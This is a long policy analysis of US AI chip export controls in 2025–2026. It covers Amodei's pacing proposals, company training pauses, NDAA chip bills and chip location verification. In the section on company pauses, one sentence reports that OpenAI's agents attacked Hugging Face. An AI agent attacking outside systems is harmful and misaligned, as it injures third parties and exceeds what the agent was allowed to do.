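Anthropic often argues in the same terms. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who leads its national security policy, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap with America. He faulted the Biden administration for moving too slowly to extend America's lead. Anthropic has also written that democracies must lead in AI and can then shape the rules and norms that govern it. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei compared the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

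Amodei gave a different reason in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. If the two countries are evenly matched, he said, each will have reason to keep pushing forward, and opponents of American safety laws will be right that slowing down lets China get ahead. A country that stays ahead by holding its rival back has more time for care than one that stays ahead by accelerating. With a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead. He warned that this might prove futile.

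The plan works only if the lead is longer than the time safety requires. Amodei's 2025 example left a comfortable margin, but his figures from late 2026 do not. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In his September essay, he had hoped for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. An American slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down.

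*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) takes this argument further. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. It would resume work only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

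An American slowdown may shrink the US lead over China by less than the length of the slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chinese companies distil American models and could steal their weights and algorithms, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. The more China relies on copying, the more an American slowdown would slow it too. Better weight security would weaken this effect, because more of China's progress would then be its own and would continue during the American slowdown.

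Trading the lead for an agreement has a different drawback. A hawk can reasonably say that offering to lift the controls weakens them before any deal is made. If allies expect Washington to give up the controls, they have less reason to impose their own, and companies will hold on to their Chinese customers in the hope of selling to them again. But if the government rules out ever lifting the controls, China gets nothing in return for agreeing to limits, and the controls stop being useful as leverage.

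### Whether companies spend a lead on caution

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They said companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Two leading companies slowed some of their work soon afterwards.

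Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. The pause is weak evidence that companies use a lead to be more careful, because it came about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have been fixing a specific failure, which a company might do even when it is behind its competitors.

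Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Even a hawk could support the security work, since stolen weights would cut the American lead.

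If the delay had set Anthropic's progress back by the full six weeks, it would have used up 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The actual loss was probably far smaller. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is two or three days, roughly 1% of the lead, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The estimate also doesn't account for Anthropic moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out.

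Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. He suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives estimates of how long such waits would delay different milestones if companies kept to them while AI was rapidly improving AI. The estimates for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland.

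| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

All of these numbers come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their broad agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even so, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of the American lead if China didn't slow down too, and it would still be much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to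 slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

The 2026 pauses show that leading companies will accept some delay, but not that the chip controls made them willing to. Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a large concession by Anthropic to OpenAI and Google, regardless of its effect on competition with China. Export controls widen the US lead over China without changing how close American companies are to one another, so those companies can end up using the extra time to compete with each other instead of working on safety.

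In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei described law as the remedy, since the same law can bind all American companies, though none binds both the United States and China. His September plan accordingly asked companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government support where the law hindered them. Without limits set by law or coordination, a larger lead over China mostly gives American companies more room to race each other.

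### What Amodei wants done about chips

Amodei has called for a slowdown but still supports export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the last step of his plan as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomes the incident hotline but still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

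*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to go beyond existing export controls by including the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts in the annual defence bill. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, the three acts would restrict chip sales to foreign competitors, require ways to detect smuggling, and stop China from getting advanced chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers. Mowshowitz also reports that Amodei responds to the worry that caution helps China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

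Amodei wants the controls for the slack they provide, not to offer in exchange for an agreement, as Wright would. This lets him ask for the same chip bills as the hawks. He and the hawks are likely to disagree about the domestic half of his programme, which would let the government block an American company's training run. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, had already rejected his September proposal on competitive grounds. Feith, who wants strict export controls and light regulation at home, could support all of Amodei's chip bills and still oppose the slowdown they are meant to allow.

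## The fight in Congress, from the GAIN AI Act to the 2026 defence bill

In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia attacked it as the work of AI "doomers", and congressional leaders left it out of that year's defence act. By early December 2026 they had agreed to put three other chip bills, which Amodei and the hawks both support, into the next defence act. Hawks and safety advocates worked together on both attempts, mostly using the hawks' arguments.

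Supporters chose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets American defence policy, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A president who dislikes one provision has to veto the whole act or accept it. But the House and Senate start with separate versions, and their leaders settle the differences largely in private. A provision that one chamber has approved can be dropped at that stage without a recorded vote.

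### Putting American buyers first

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to fill orders from customers in the United States before selling advanced AI chips to "countries of concern", such as China. Nvidia could still have sold to China if it had enough chips for everyone, but in a shortage Chinese buyers would have had to wait behind every American company that wanted the same product.

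MacKenzie points out in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* that buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead in late 2024, and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later told investors "everything's sold out". With chips this scarce, giving American buyers priority would have come close to banning sales of the same chips to China, but it would have done less to stop sales of older chips that American companies no longer wanted.

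Priority for American buyers, like the similar condition in the later H200 rule, suited hawks better than safety advocates. It might reduce the number of groups able to build a dangerous system, but it would also help the leading groups move faster.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, nevertheless became one of the bill's main organisers. It brought together a group of national security experts who wrote to congressional leaders in autumn 2025, in the same week that Trump and Xi discussed chip sales during trade talks. The signatories included:

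- Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term;
- David Feith and Chris McGuire, both formerly of the National Security Council;
- Stewart Baker, a former assistant secretary of homeland security;
- Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass.

ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former undersecretary of the Army and acting undersecretary of defense, also signed. He argued that American companies make the best chips and American laboratories need more of them, so the laboratories should come first. MacKenzie reports no argument from him about accidents or loss of control.

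Carson may have chosen the case most likely to persuade a Republican Congress, or he may have believed it. The letter shows how the alliance worked. An advocacy group organised it, and officials with careers in defence and intelligence gave the bill credibility with hawks. They could sign without accepting any claim about AI catastrophe.

### Nvidia's campaign against "doomers"

Nvidia could have made as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year. It lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, a Republican senator's proposal, by calling it a product of left-wing paranoia spread by "doomers", a mocking name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. By using the word, Nvidia connected the bill to effective altruism.

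The campaign gave Republicans a way to oppose the bill without appearing soft on China. A senator who stopped supporting the bill could claim to be rejecting a scheme by Democrats and their donors. The campaign also shifted the argument away from whether an American company should have to wait while Nvidia filled a Chinese order, a hard question for Nvidia to answer in front of Republican voters.

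Banks responded in the same terms, calling his proposal an "America First amendment" and saying on Steve Bannon's podcast that nothing was more America First than keeping American chips from the country's enemies. Nvidia's description of the bill shocked many of its Republican supporters.

Nvidia was partly right about the bill's supporters, since people concerned about AI risk did back it and helped to organise the campaign. But Pottinger and Feith had both worked for Trump and had their own reasons to worry about China. The "doomer" label also fitted the bill badly, because someone who wanted to slow AI development everywhere would be unlikely to start by sending more chips to American laboratories.

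The attack seems to have had little effect in the Senate, whose version of the defence bill included the GAIN AI Act. The Senate passed that version by 77 votes to 20 in October, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Senators were voting on the entire defence bill, so the result doesn't show how many cared about chips, but the Act's inclusion means that Nvidia had failed to get it removed before the vote.

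### How the bill fell out

Nvidia succeeded in keeping the GAIN AI Act out of the final text when congressional leaders combined the two chambers' versions. The White House supported its campaign, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية). Nvidia hoped to earn $50 billion in China, and Banks later said it had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him.

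White House support probably mattered more than the talk of doomers. Republican leaders had little reason to fight their own president over one provision in an enormous bill. Trump was also about to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which he announced that December, and a law giving other buyers priority over Chinese ones would have got in the way.

The January 2026 H200 rule includes a weaker form of the idea behind the GAIN AI Act, the condition that sales to China must not delay American orders. BIS can drop that condition on its own, while repealing the act would have required Congress.

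### A broader set of bills

The hawks returned in 2026 with more ambitious proposals, including Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which Sacks had linked to Democrats and Anthropic in January. Banks took up the Senate version. By April, Inside AI Policy's *China hawks rally behind House action on tougher export controls* (2026) was reporting wide support among hawks for the House's action.

| Bill | Senate sponsor | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Main effect |
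| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks | Approved 42–2, January 2026 | Bars the best chips from China for a time and lets Congress review other licences |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton | Approved 42–0, March 2026 | Requires ways to track exported chips |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts | Approved, 2026 | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment |

Under the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia could have sold to China once its American customers had their chips. The newer AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, even if American buyers had all the chips they wanted, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, presumably including the H200.

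The power to block licences may be weaker than it sounds. Congress already has a similar period to object to large arms sales, but to stop one it has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. If the chip provision works the same way, opponents of a licence would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

Earlier disclosure might matter more. The public learned the details of the H200 licences only when Mast released the records, months after BIS had approved them. Under the bill, members of Congress could have objected before Nvidia shipped any of the chips. Fear of bad publicity could also discourage some companies from applying.

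Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). In response to reports that the Chip Security and MATCH acts would also be included, a Chinese embassy spokesman accused Washington of politicising trade and warned of damage to supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By Feith's account, Chinese threats of retaliation had helped persuade the administration to shelve an earlier export rule. Such threats would be less effective against a statute, because the president could not simply withdraw it.

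Two of the bills' Republican backers, Ricketts and Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had signed the April 2025 letter asking the administration to withdraw the diffusion rule. Ricketts later sponsored the MATCH Act, and Wicker agreed to include the Chip Security Act in a package of amendments to the defence bill. Their positions are consistent if they objected to rationing chips for friendly countries. The new bills were aimed much more directly at China, although the MATCH Act would still put heavy pressure on allies.

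Most of the technology industry opposed the bills. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a September letter from groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. The groups argued that the Chip Security Act would make foreign customers distrust American products. Anthropic was the notable exception among the big AI companies. OpenAI may not have shared every objection, but its membership in the council shows that an AI developer could want more chips for American laboratories without joining the alliance.

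Some conservatives also opposed the bills. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued that Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. The argument was similar to Nvidia's claim that the United States wins by selling chips, but Tiahrt did not attack doomers.

### Forcing allies to restrict their equipment

The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. China buys many of them from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. If a Chinese factory can get a similar machine from an American ally, American controls are less effective and American toolmakers lose the sale. The bill's Senate sponsors therefore presented it as a way both to level the playing field for American technology and to restrain China.

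As introduced in April 2026, the bill would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced equipment. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines. The October 2022 rule used a similar method to restrict chips made in Taiwan.

ASML's machines use light to print circuits on silicon. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML has never shipped China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government also restricted some older deep ultraviolet machines in 2023. The MATCH Act would cover more of these older machines and tighten the rules on servicing those already in China.

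The Dutch company ASML got nearly a third of its revenue from China in 2025 and expects about a fifth in 2026. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

#### Whether the two groups had different reasons

Hawks and safety advocates gave very similar reasons in public for restricting equipment. Mast, Feith and Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra all argued that China needs foreign machines to catch up.

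But the two groups' beliefs about timing ought to lead them to different priorities. A new machine takes time to install and then produces chips for years, so blocking its sale mostly reduces China's output later. That suits a hawk who expects a contest lasting decades. An advocate who expects dangerous AI within two years should care more about ending servicing. Machines already in Chinese factories need maintenance to keep running, so withdrawing it could reduce output much sooner than blocking new sales.

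Safety advocates also have more to lose than hawks by angering allies. An international agreement to limit AI would need inspectors who could work out how many chips each country had, and the Dutch and Japanese companies know where their chipmaking machines went. An independent Chinese equipment industry would make the chips harder to count. Hawks want allied cooperation too, but those who don't expect an agreement with Beijing have less need to preserve that cooperation for later talks.

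#### The case for persuasion

The Dutch government says each country should set its own export rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". The Dutch had already shown they would restrict sales after negotiation, and a government that agrees with a rule has more reason to enforce it than one acting under threat. The American industry groups similarly argued that the bill would undermine diplomacy.

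Coercion could also weaken American power in the long run. If using American parts brought ASML and Tokyo Electron's machines under American law, the companies would have an incentive to remove those parts. DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML* reports that the Netherlands has taken its fight to Brussels, so a dispute with one ally could become one with the European Union.

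ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that losing access to foreign machines would make Chinese companies build their own faster, according to Stanciuc. That worry is reasonable, but it matters less to anyone who thinks the next few years are the most important. China also had good reasons to develop its own machines before Congress considered the bill. ASML would benefit if politicians accepted Dassen's argument, because it sells machines to China.

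The strongest reason for a deadline is that each ally may be waiting for the others to act. If the Netherlands restricts a machine and Japan sells a substitute, ASML loses money and China still equips its factory. A common deadline removes some of that risk, since each government knows Washington will restrict its competitors too. Persuasion could in principle do the same, but four years after the October 2022 rule, China was still buying huge amounts of allied equipment.

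The negotiators moved some way towards the Dutch position. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the revised bill provides for talks with major allies before the administration has to impose controls beyond American borders. The earlier version would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised one would let them do so with American permission. This compromise would most disappoint people who want quick results, although officials could still refuse permission.

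### The defence bill in December 2026

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. The bill had stalled in the full Senate until after the November elections. Meanwhile, the allegations about Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy made Nvidia a much less useful ally for Republicans.

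House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Scissors and Wong (2026) argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China could use. Neither argument was new, but the scandal gave people who already held such views a better chance to act on them.

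On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts in the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, describes this as the first time he had signalled support for them. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed. The three did not include the Remote Access Security Act, which members had also been promoting, but the AI OVERWATCH Act has its own provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips in foreign data centres.

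Scott then opened a hearing at which senators questioned Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive after 11 days out of the job. Scott described AI as a race that the United States must win to preserve its sovereignty and dominance (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called for limits on AI development, then said that whatever people thought of AI regulation, nobody she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

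Warren's remark explains much of why the chip bills got further than proposals to regulate AI at home. She and Scott could agree on keeping chips from China without agreeing on what American companies should be allowed to build. The remark also shows how much safety advocates concede when they rely on this argument, because a senator can accept all of it and still vote against every domestic safeguard.

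Banks returned to his earlier defeat at the hearing. When Huang said that American companies should get the most advanced chips, Banks asked why Nvidia had spent so much opposing a bill to put American buyers first. Banks also said that Huang had called the bill harmful to the country. Huang replied that he did not recall saying that and did not know the details of the bill.

By 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that they had made only minor changes to the three bills and expected to publish the package within days. The bills had therefore got past the stage where the GAIN AI Act failed, but their effect could still depend heavily on the details, especially any power for the president to waive the restrictions.

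Trump had not publicly endorsed the three bills. He had repeatedly said that China should not be able to buy Blackwell or the newer Vera Rubin chips, so the ban would require little change in his position. Congressional review of other licences would constrain him more, because approving H200 sales as part of a trade deal would now give opponents a month to organise.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, was more cautious. He guessed that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was up to 65%, and he expected Trump to get something in return. Congress had not yet passed any of them.

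Nvidia also had less immediate income to protect than in 2025, since it had stopped shipping H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country. But the scandal and Nvidia's weaker position can't fully explain the bills' progress. Banks had got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate legislation in July, four months before Huang resigned, and two earlier House committee votes had been unanimous or nearly so.

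If the 18 months began when Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, the Blackwell ban would last until at least June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. Nvidia is already selling the next generation, so by then Blackwell would be an older chip, much as the H200 was when Trump approved it for China. A hawk who wants to deny China advanced chips for good would have to win the argument again, while a safety advocate who expects dangerous AI before then might think those 18 months mattered most.

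## The Chip Security Act and checking where chips go

Export controls work only if chips stay with the buyers BIS approved, but smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, would require exporters to use some method of detecting such diversion. Hawks want the checks to stop chips reaching China, while many safety researchers also want chips that could one day be used to verify an international agreement on AI. Inspectors would then have to count chips in the United States as well as in China.

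### How many chips get through

The smuggling estimate Feith gave the Senate, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, matches the one in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch is 90% confident that the true figure is within the range he cited. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power.

Epoch made the estimate in two ways and combined the results. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or been smuggled to China, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by what each one probably sells, and got about 700,000.

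Almost nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, the prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro and reports about the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations in court. If either case turned out much smaller than it looks, the first method would give a much lower figure.

The estimate depends even more on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that between 10% and 80% is detected, with a median of 25%. If investigators had firm evidence of 200,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 250,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2 million at 10%. Epoch based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are a reasonable starting point but weak evidence about chip smuggling.

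Earlier estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch's. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) covers only 2024, and ChinaTalk later extended that work to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
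| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used CNAS's method for estimating sales by Chinese dealers. Some of the data is also limited. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called this data patchy and likely unreliable.

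Customs records are evidence that doesn't depend on dealers or indictments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large fits the other evidence, though two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons.

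### What BIS can check

Jacob Feldgoise, one of three CSET researchers who studied ways to locate exported chips, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies that report themselves, and visits to buyers abroad. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. But foreign factories make most of the chips that American companies sell abroad, so US officials have few chances to stop a diverted shipment themselves. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

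BIS is also short of people and money for the job. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends that BIS hire more investigators, post staff in the countries that chips pass through, and buy better tools for analysing supply chains, but it doesn't say how many more staff or how much more money BIS needs. The share of smuggling that BIS catches would be a better measure of its capacity than its budget, but nobody knows that share. Epoch assumes 25% of smuggling is caught, and that figure includes cases that journalists found.

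### Locating a chip by timing its reply

The most promising remote check uses a ping, a message that asks for an immediate reply. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

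maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

The formula divides by 2 because the signal has to go there and back.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 600 kilometres away. Hainan, in the far south of China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip isn't on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. It is probably within 400 kilometres of the server, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its full speed.

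A slow reply proves much less. If the answer takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,750 kilometres away, an area that includes much of China. It could also be in Singapore, on a congested network. An investigator would have to try a closer server or send someone to look.

Critics say smugglers could fool the system by rerouting the signal or adding artificial delays, according to CSIS. Those tricks make a chip look further away, so they can't make a chip in Shanghai reply quickly to a server in Singapore. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that timed checks are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. The checks depend on the secret key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

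Timed location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, 32 kilometres adds only about a third of a millisecond to a signal's round trip, so small network delays can hide the difference. A timed check could not reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia, but it could show that neither was in China.

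Checking a chip's location also cannot show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might run cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. A chip that doesn't respond to a check may still be where it should be, because some data centres have no outside internet connection and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

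The checks would be cheap. CSIS estimates that a company like Nvidia would need a firmware update costing less than $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that range is roughly the price of 600 H100s. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in none of them did physical inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still thinks inspections are useful for following up. Timed signals can pick out suspicious chips, and inspectors can then find out what happened to them.

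### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 8 May 2025. His version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. It also required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with. The House version followed a week later. The U.S. Congress record lists four Republican and four Democratic sponsors, including Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, who had supported the diffusion rule.

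In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) softened the bill by extending the time allowed for location verification from 180 days to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a longer text in March 2026.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic checks | Location verification within 180 days | A mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, within 1 year |
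| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Final rule within 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after 1 year | Due after 2 years |
| Adopting stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate, within 2 more years | Commerce may require them, within 2 more years |
| Government record of chip locations and users | Optional | Optional |

The 2026 text allows about four kinds of mechanism, including timed signals and "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and requires only one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists attestations, in which a company vouches for where its chips are. Supporters give different accounts of who chooses the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies can choose the one that suits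 them, while Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the March 2026 text as leaving the choice to Commerce. Both can be right, because Commerce could approve several methods and let each company pick one.

How well the law works will depend largely on how Commerce uses this freedom. The CSET researchers judged five kinds of check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals passed. If Commerce accepted a company's word or a video tour, exporters could comply with the law without making smuggling much harder.

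Rehman, a critic who wants the bill to be stronger, objects to the word "periodic". A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating items off the site first. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by making some visits at random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal background and concedes that "periodic" need not mean regular, so Commerce could still require surprise visits. But the bill doesn't oblige Commerce to do so, and a company facing the cost and disruption of inspections will prefer scheduled visits.

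The other complaint is about the deadlines. If the bill became law in late December 2026 with the committee's timetable, the basic checks could come as late as December 2027, and stronger ones as late as December 2030. Under the original timetable, the latest dates would have been June 2027 and December 2029. Rehman expects dangerous AI before some of these deadlines and wants the public to press Commerce to act sooner. A hawk who expects decades of competition would worry less about the extra year than about the change from "must" to "may", which would let Commerce study stronger mechanisms without adopting any.

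CSIS takes the opposing view that major design changes usually take two to three years, even if companies start at once. That is a good argument against rushing new hardware, but a timed check may need only new firmware. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that companies could have in place in about a year. So a year looks reasonable for the basic requirement, but three more years for the stronger mechanisms is harder to justify to anyone who shares Rehman's expectations.

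### Nvidia's objections and China's suspicions

CSIS says that Nvidia, AMD and Intel worry less about the cost of these mechanisms than about how foreign customers will see them. Buyers in Asia or the Middle East may see a chip with such a mechanism as a tool of American regulation. Another objection is that any feature that makes a chip contact a remote server gives attackers a new way to spy on it or sabotage it.

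China objected to such features before Congress had required any. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a few weeks after the US government agreed to let the company sell that chip in China again. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The regulator cited claims from American experts that someone could remotely locate or disable the chips. Nvidia strongly denied that they had any backdoors.

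The Cotton bill gave Beijing a reason to be suspicious of future chips, though it does not show that the H20 had a backdoor. As introduced, the bill would have required Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. A security scare about Nvidia also helped Beijing persuade Chinese companies to buy domestic processors, as it wanted them to do.

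CSIS compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device backed by the US National Security Agency. The government could obtain the device's keys, so foreign companies marketed their alternatives as more private, and American companies lost business. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risk, rejects the comparison because the Clipper chip would have let officials read private messages, while a location check reveals only where a chip is, not the data on it. The group also says that companies would keep the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

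The reply about messages is convincing, but the one about who holds the data is weaker. The bill would let Commerce keep its own record of each chip's location and user, and demand that information from licence holders. The Action Fund's reassurance is true only if Commerce chooses not to use this power. Rehman, another safety-minded supporter, thinks Commerce should have to keep the record because it would help current enforcement and might later help to verify a treaty.

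The industry's claim that the checks might not work is now much less convincing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

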